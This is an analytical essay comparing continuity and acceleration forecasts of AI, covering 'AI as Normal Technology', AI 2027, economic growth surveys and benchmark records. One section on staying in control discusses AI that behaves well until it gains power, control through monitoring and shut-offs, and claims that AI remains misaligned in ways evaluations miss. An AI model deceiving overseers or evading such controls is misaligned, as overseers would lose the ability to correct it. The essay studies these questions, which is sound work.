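| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score shows progress only in AI methods. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

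Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In hospitals, where it had to warn doctors before they acted, it missed two-thirds of cases.

Learning from mistakes also takes longer in the world than in a game. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to collect data. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra attributes this delay to both the wait for data and people's reluctance to be test subjects.

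Even a reliable product may have little effect until people reorganise their work around it. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

The economist Krugman agrees that electrification is a good precedent but gives equal weight to two others. Radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War, and the later boom from information technology ended disappointingly early. These cases make the timing of AI's economic effects look harder to predict than electrification alone would suggest.

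Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, products based on it take three more, and adoption and reorganisation take another fifteen. If AI makes the development of methods ten times as fast, the total falls only from 20 years to 18.2. But if AI also halves the time for the other stages, by building the products and helping firms reorganise, the total falls to 9.2 years. The argument for continuity therefore depends more on whether AI can speed up its own adoption than on whether it can speed up research.

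### Can people stay in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They want to prevent a loss of control by limiting how much power people give AI systems, instead of relying on giving very powerful systems the right goals. They propose borrowing methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system only the access its task requires. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work, and they think businesses will mostly pay for it willingly, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

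They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who can use AI themselves. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear of a disastrous misunderstanding by arguing that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, its owner would stop using it long before anyone considered putting it in charge of a factory. This process would catch a clumsy system, but not one that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to watch it. That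 is reassuring only if those checks work, which is one of the main points on which the two sides disagree.

### A forecast, a worldview or advice?

Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. They aim to describe the median outcome but give no probabilities. In their guide, they call the thesis a worldview and a "very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, saying that such forecasting only makes sense to people who already expect superintelligence.

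It is hard to see how a thesis can be both nearly tautological and a median forecast. A reader can accept the weak claim that benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy AI without accepting the stronger claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

The median is also a fragile baseline here. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Suppose the future will be either normal or explosive, with little in between. The median outcome is normal if the normal future has a probability of 55 percent and explosive if it has a probability of 45 percent, so a small change of opinion would switch the baseline from one to the other.

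In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advise governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and to avoid restricting advanced AI to a few companies. They think the restriction would concentrate power and make things worse if AI is a normal technology. Like Kahn's optimism about growth, their baseline is partly meant to change what people do. They are open about this, writing that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the AI systems. If those limits hold only because people choose to keep them, the forecast depends on people following the advice.

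### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the *AI 2027* team. That November, they published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk, under the title *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

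The most important point of agreement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They also agreed that AI would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks but might still fail to book a flight in 2029, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

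| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI come about? | Slowly, through feedback from the real world | More likely than not within a decade, after AI automates AI research |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about replacing workers; people will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years | Some tests are important evidence about automating AI research |
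| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Yes, other controls will help manage it | Only weaker AI; the controls would fail as AI became superhuman |
| Would self-improvement lead to an explosion? | No, outside bottlenecks would limit it | Yes, they expect rapid gains |

Both sides agreed that alignment, which here means training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations, is unsolved. They also agreed that on the current path AI would stay misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. This weakens the argument from a good track record, because a record is less informative if the tests behind it miss some bad behaviour. It also strengthens the case for controls that don't depend on the AI's goals.

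Some of the agreement has not lasted. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but by November 2026 the *AI 2027* group gave it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Both had also agreed that until strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool, unable to work alone for long periods. In a May 2026 newsletter post about an operating system that Google's AI agents had built for $917, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. They also criticised Google for not releasing the code or the prompt, which was many thousands of lines long.

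The statement's prediction that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 already looks wrong for mathematics. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of speed limits, since a computer can check a proof without a clinical trial or a road test, but it suggests that fields without those limits can change very quickly.

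### What official growth forecasts assume

Official economic forecasts are the most widely used continuity baselines. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives typical government and private forecasts of US growth as 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Growth averaged 2.4 percent over the previous five years, so these forecasters expect it to slow. Any boost they expect from AI must be too small to offset whatever they expect to slow growth, such as an ageing population.

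Karger and colleagues also collect separate estimates of AI's economic effect, including those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The estimates are only roughly comparable because they use different measures of output, including total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital).

| Estimate | Measure | Added by AI per year | Added after ten years |
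|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | About 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | GDP | About 0.15 points | 1.5% |
| OECD | Labour productivity in countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 points | 4–14% |

At the top of the OECD's range, AI would raise growth from 2 percent to a little over 3 percent, assuming the 2 percent baseline includes none of AI's effect. None of the estimates describes anything like an intelligence explosion.

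Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked what growth would be if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably. The experts included 69 economists and 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy. "Superforecasters" are people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

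| Group | Late 2020s, overall | Late 2020s, rapid AI | Late 2040s, overall | Late 2040s, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

At 3.5 percent a year, the economy doubles in about 20 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. That would be a large change, but Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* notes that it would only roughly match the post-war boom. So the economists expect growth to stay within its historical range even after a break in AI capability. Many of them gave the same reasons as Narayanan and Kapoor, such as slow adoption and the history of earlier technologies.

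The headline forecast does not show how much the scenarios differ. Economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. According to Morningstar, they forecast growth in 2050 of 2 percent with slow progress and 2.8 percent with moderate progress. The probability-weighted average of all three scenarios is about 2.6 percent, and without the rapid scenario it is 2.4 percent. A one-in-seven chance of AI surpassing people at most tasks therefore adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the average, and a planner who sees only the average would not know about that chance.

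Only about 3 percent of invited experts completed the survey, so it may not represent the profession well. Respondents' forecasts of long-run growth differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. More evidence of fast AI progress may therefore do little to reduce their disagreement about growth.

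Someone can also forecast modest growth and still be worried about AI. Görgen (2026) reports in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now".

### Is adoption really slow?

By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, whereas only 20 percent had adopted personal computers within three years after they reached the mass market. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a free website is much easier than buying a computer, and that people used AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. The study behind these figures estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percent, so it assumed that people produce about 25 percent more in an hour of work with AI.

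With the same gain per hour, using AI for 40 percent of working hours would raise productivity by 10 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 1 percentage point a year, well inside the OECD's range. Ordinary adoption of 2024-quality AI could therefore noticeably raise growth without making it explosive. Better AI would add to this by raising the gain per hour.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a new capability, from diffusion, in which people learn to use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. These figures are good reasons to distrust user counts, but they date from 2024 and 2025, and low initial use is weak evidence of how quickly use will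 grow. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster than in the past.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, compared with the 13 percent relative decline they reported in 2025. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may explain at least part of it. The Banque de France (2026) reports in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment.

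Hiring can fall for some time before total employment noticeably drops. Suppose 10 percent of a firm's staff leave each year, young people make up a third of their replacements, and the firm cuts its hiring of young people by 15 percent. Its workforce then shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, which is easy to miss among normal changes in staffing.

Employment figures can't yet show which default is right, because both sides would predict a calm labour market in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also expect AI to be a normal technology until it approaches strong AGI, with workers moving to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs. A sudden, widespread loss of jobs would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but its absence is only weak evidence for it.

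### What if laboratories change first?

Most of the speed limits hardly apply to an AI company's own research. The company doesn't need to wait for a customer or a regulator, its staff are eager early adopters, and much of its work is code that computers can test. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, TIME reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of the code used to develop the company's future models. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (May 2026) noted that people still directed the research.

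AI research could speed up dramatically while hospitals and law firms change slowly. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, raises the possibility that most of the public and policymakers would hardly notice such an acceleration at first. In that case, economic statistics would give little early warning. Most of the events in *AI 2027* take place inside one company and a few government offices, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent them.

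Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. A better medical AI, for example, would still need trials with patients. They maintain that their thesis would hold even if AI could improve itself, but concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. The concession seems right, but it fits poorly with their advice that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views.

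Slow diffusion also offers little protection against misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company around AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their argument about jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify restrictions on what companies release. They argue that restrictions would gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best ones, and that governments should use the time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. This work would have to keep pace with new AI capabilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government as bad at it.

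### Does an account of causes protect the default?

Kahn and Wiener excluded depression and stagnation from their projection by definition, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly give arguments for excluding an explosion. They allow for sudden improvements in AI methods but describe speed limits that would keep these from quickly transforming the economy, and a critic can examine each limit separately. Their default could still hold after a sudden change in AI capability that would invalidate a simple extrapolation of benchmark scores.

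But they do rule some things out in advance. They leave out military AI because it is secret and follows its own dynamics, although rivalry between armed forces is one of the most likely reasons for adopting AI hastily. And because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to describe any world beyond the one they foresee.

*AI as Normal Technology* also treats catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. The objection is arithmetically sound. If there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is zero and a 50 percent chance that it is 10 percent, the overall risk is 5 percent. Someone who has to decide before the research is finished should treat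 it much like any other 5 percent risk.

A forecast can identify real obstacles and still be wrong, as the International Energy Agency's solar projections were. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise identify real obstacles but don't estimate how quickly people could overcome them. Their timeline of "decades" could mean twenty years or sixty, which would call for quite different plans.

The continuity default for AI assumes that organisations will keep adopting technology at human speed, whereas Kahn and Wiener's projection relied on governments knowing how to keep an economy growing. The assumption about adoption has much more historical support, but that support comes from technologies that could not help with their own adoption. New firms that use AI from the start could also take business from older ones without waiting for them to reorganise. If such firms began to displace established competitors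 within a few years across many industries, the default's most important assumption would be failing, even if every organisation still changed slowly.

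## Which default has forecast AI better since 2021?

Since 2021, acceleration forecasters, who tend to expect AI's established trends to speed up, have been more accurate about what AI can do and what AI companies earn. Continuity forecasters, who tend to expect those trends to carry on or slow down, have been more accurate about the wider economy and public opinion. The comparison is rough because hardly anyone holds purely to either default.

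### School mathematics and the Olympiad

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on four benchmarks, or standard AI tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. Steinhardt and the test's other creators had already calculated that, if the trend in scores with model size continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40 percent. GPT-3, one of the largest models at the time, had fewer than 10^12.

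The forecasters were much more optimistic. They expected a score of 12.7 percent in mid-2022, 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025, which Steinhardt found hard to believe. *AI's bewildering rate of change* reports that the best score in 2022 was 50 percent, so AI reached in one year roughly the level the forecasters expected after four. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt places the first year's results in the far right tail of the forecasts, meaning that the forecasters had considered such high scores very unlikely.

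The result was about three years ahead of the forecast path, less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a jump. But the forecast would have badly misled anyone who planned around it.

The forecasters were too cautious in some areas, but they overestimated progress on a test of how well image-recognition models cope with deliberately altered pictures. Steinhardt adjusted quickly. In mid-2022 he made his own forecasts for the following year, and the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, so he had been slightly too optimistic. Starting again from the latest figures removed much of the error, as it had with Kahn's projections.

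In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems.

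| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One way to compare two groups of forecasters is to divide the probability one group gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave. On the Olympiad, the specialists' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. On this evidence alone, a reader who began by trusting the two groups equally should now be about 79 percent confident in the specialists. The other rows also favor the specialists, but multiplying all four ratios together would overstate the evidence, because the same improvements in language models drove every result.

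A bet from February 2022 compares the two defaults more directly. Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve smoothly, put the probability of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at about 8 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance in sudden leaps, put it at more than 16 percent. Yudkowsky gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, which is modest evidence for his view, though he also thought it unlikely enough that losing the bet need not have surprised him.

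An earlier review of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. An acceleration forecaster who raised every number would therefore have made some forecasts worse.

### Which trend should forecasters have extended?

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical of the public.

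| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
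| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. This comparison is the closest thing in the record to a fair test of the two outlooks on the same questions, but it is a weak test because 90 percent of all respondents expected the machines by 2040.

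Epoch AI found the error on revenue most striking. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, and many assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. It grew 4.8-fold. Better data would have removed only part of the error, because tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion.

Acceleration forecasters also had disappointments in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, with AI perhaps handling eight-hour programming tasks by August. By one measure, progress was about 50 percent faster than its historical rate, but there was no very large jump, despite much bigger training runs.

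Most AI forecasts for 2026 were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own predictions alongside those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

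Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. His predictions often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Kahn and Wiener faced the same choice in 1967 and gave too much weight to the recent boom, whereas in 2025 the recent boom was the better guide. Much of the success of forecasters who predicted acceleration therefore came from extending the right trend, which a continuity forecaster could have done too.

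Todd and most of the other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared. AI company leaders were too optimistic, though less than their reputation suggests. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes Kokotajlo's earlier story, "What 2026 Looks Like", as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed it. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. The story was clearly wrong about AI propaganda, which Kokotajlo concedes has been less effective than he feared.

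*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains more numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. At that rate, a change that takes nine months in the story takes about fourteen in reality. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

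These averages depend on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions in the February grading concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Alexander had also suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, with about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster, so he expected reality to be somewhat slower.

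*AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5 percent, so a forecast of no improvement would have been closer. *AI 2027* was more accurate about hacking, which it described as a side effect of training AI to write code. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which by April 2026 had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. The *AI 2027 tracker*, which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, also shows risks arriving before capabilities.

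Some of the praise has been too generous. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that progress was about a month behind the scenario and that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That is hard to reconcile with the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was still only 81 percent in December.

*AI 2027* underestimated the leading AI company's revenue. It forecast annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had about $20 billion, and $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion, according to Todd. The second forecast was more than 40 percent too low, even though the scenario was widely criticised as hype. Other forecasts were too high. *AI 2027* had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. It also gave the leader an advantage of three to nine months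 over its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual lead among American companies at zero to two months.

**Research speed** is the most important part of the forecast and the hardest to check. In the story, AI speeds up progress on AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February that the real speedup was behind the story's, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. At that point, a forecaster who assumed continuity, and so expected useful tools but no great change in the pace of research, still looked right.

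Measurements of how much AI speeds up programming varied widely. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they used early-2025 AI tools. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made coding about 4 times as fast on average, but they may well overestimate the tools they build.

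Then METR's November study of Anthropic put AI's effect on research ahead of the story's schedule. This is the best single piece of evidence for the acceleration default, but Lorica notes that much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier research. Between February and November, the assessment of AI's effect on research moved from behind schedule to ahead of it, partly because AI improved and partly because the evidence changed.

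Continuity was the better default on both China and public opinion, at least until the summer of 2026. *AI 2027* expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects and make acquiring computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this by August. The group also found that leading American companies had weaker security than the scenario assumed. The scenario's biggest error was on public concern about AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey chosen to measure it, though the group now doubts that the survey was a good choice.

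FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed to *AI 2027*'s timeline research, thinks the scenario did better at forecasting relations between the American government and AI companies. In the story, the Defense Department works more closely with the leading company, and officials later push out employees sympathetic to AI safety. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026 it refused some of the government's terms, and the Defense Secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk", a decision that a federal judge blocked. FutureSearch treats this as a parallel, but a public quarrel between the government and a leading company is nearly the opposite of the partnership in the story. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that safety would become a political dispute, but it was wrong about much of how that would happen.

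### Jumps and steep trends in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

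Odds of success measure such a rise better than percentage points do, because going from 2 to 4 percent can be as large a step as going from 10 to 20. If the score is treated as a success rate, the odds rose from at most 1:99 to about 2.4:1, which is nearly eight doublings in eight months. On the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from about 3 percent in May 2025 to 95.8 percent in November 2026, or nine and a half doublings in eighteen months. By this measure, progress was about twice as fast on the new test.

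In a comment published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called an earlier Astra model a meaningful step up. That model scored 99.9 percent, but with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis*. Older models had been tested under less favourable conditions. The rise from March to November looks more like a jump than anything else in the 2026 record. However, the test had no scores before March, so there was no earlier trend to break. Its designers had also chosen tasks that AI couldn't yet do, which makes a low start and a quick rise more likely.

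In mathematics, forecasters had a longer record to go on and still did badly. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Understanding AI (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved another in November, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers.

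This came 28 years before the median forecast, making it one of the largest surprises in the history of AI forecasting, but it was not necessarily a discontinuity. AI had gone from Olympiad gold in July 2025 to 94 percent on FrontierMath in September 2026, and was solving hundreds of open problems in October. This resembles the first transatlantic flight, where steady improvement in one measure crossed a threshold in another. Following the narrower trend would have helped, but it wasn't enough by itself. Todd followed FrontierMath and still expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

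Results are less dramatic on ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded them by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

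A continuity forecaster would have expected this gap between tests and jobs. But the study is a single measurement, so it shows neither a jump nor a trend. A pass mark can also hide progress, since a model that improved from 40 to 82 percent of the required standard would fail every task both times. An acceleration forecaster could reasonably say that 82 percent is close. The next round of the same tasks will be more informative than this one.

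### What the record cannot decide

Nearly all of these forecasts looked ahead four years or less. Over short periods, extending a trend usually works well, and the two defaults often predict almost the same thing. In *AI 2027*, the trends bend upwards only in 2027, so its success so far comes mainly from its surprise-free part. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves guessed in February that it would be hard to tell by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

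No intelligence explosion has happened, so forecasts of what one would look like can't be checked yet. Even strong evidence that AI is speeding up research wouldn't show whether the later steps will follow. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that the resulting AI would then quickly master all other fields, because that would require data from those fields. METR's study did not examine this question. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains some of the speed-up at Anthropic.

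Vague forecasts are another problem. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Aschenbrenner's essays and finds three on track, four still open or too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities and few dates, so their default is hard to score. Even *AI 2027*'s numbers can be ambiguous. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI can do was 1.04 times as fast as the group's central forecast, but only 0.66 times as fast as its published graph, which contained an error.

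The next year should be more informative, though one outcome would be stronger evidence than the other. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Suppose their figure is 50 percent and a continuity forecaster's is 5 percent. If AI reaches that level by then, their forecast gains on the continuity forecast by a factor of ten. If it doesn't, the continuity forecast gains by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.5). Their forecast assumes that neither companies nor governments will deliberately slow AI down, so it will go untested if either does.

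## How should a scenario writer choose the default?

A scenario writer can't choose a default on accuracy alone, because people act on what they read, as the Hudson Institute hoped they would. In the fundraising proposal attached to Kahn and Martel's 1974 memorandum, Hudson said it wanted to document an image of the future and then, "assuming the documentation goes through", to "promulgate" it. In this image, humanity goes from few and poor to many and prosperous over about five hundred years, starting in 1750. Hudson added that most of the world's intellectuals should share this view by 1977.

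Hudson wanted to persuade people because it thought that perhaps the most likely route to worldwide disaster was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which believers in limits to growth would impose excessive limits and cause the trouble they feared. It planned to invite many supporters of such limits to its conferences, which would have been a real check on its work. But an institute that has already chosen the image it wants to spread will find it harder to notice evidence against that image. Optimism also has a limited effect on an economy. It may encourage some investment, but it did not produce the 6 percent growth that Kahn and Martel projected.

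### The worst case that became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have long argued over a baseline that was too pessimistic. In RCP8.5, a greenhouse gas emissions scenario published in 2011, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that researchers chose it to represent around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Emissions had risen by 30 percent in the previous decade, so continued growth did not seem far-fetched. But the energy modellers who developed the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated badly, and many people came to describe RCP8.5 as the most likely "business as usual" future.

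Mistakenly treating RCP8.5 as the baseline changes how much progress the world seems to have made. A new medium scenario, based on current policies, has about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That is 1.7°C less than in RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C less than the average of the scenarios without climate policy. Someone using RCP8.5 would therefore credit policy and technology with more than twice as much progress as Hausfather and colleagues think justified. They add that nobody knows what would have happened without that progress.

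In *Emissions* (2020), Hausfather and Peters had already urged people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought that doing so was "not very substantive". He was right that a new label doesn't change how the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide, but it does change how much carbon dioxide readers expect, and so which sea wall or power station looks sensible.

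*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) judges that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor are implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. President Trump responded that a United Nations climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. RCP8.5 was never meant as a forecast, so that criticism does not apply to it.

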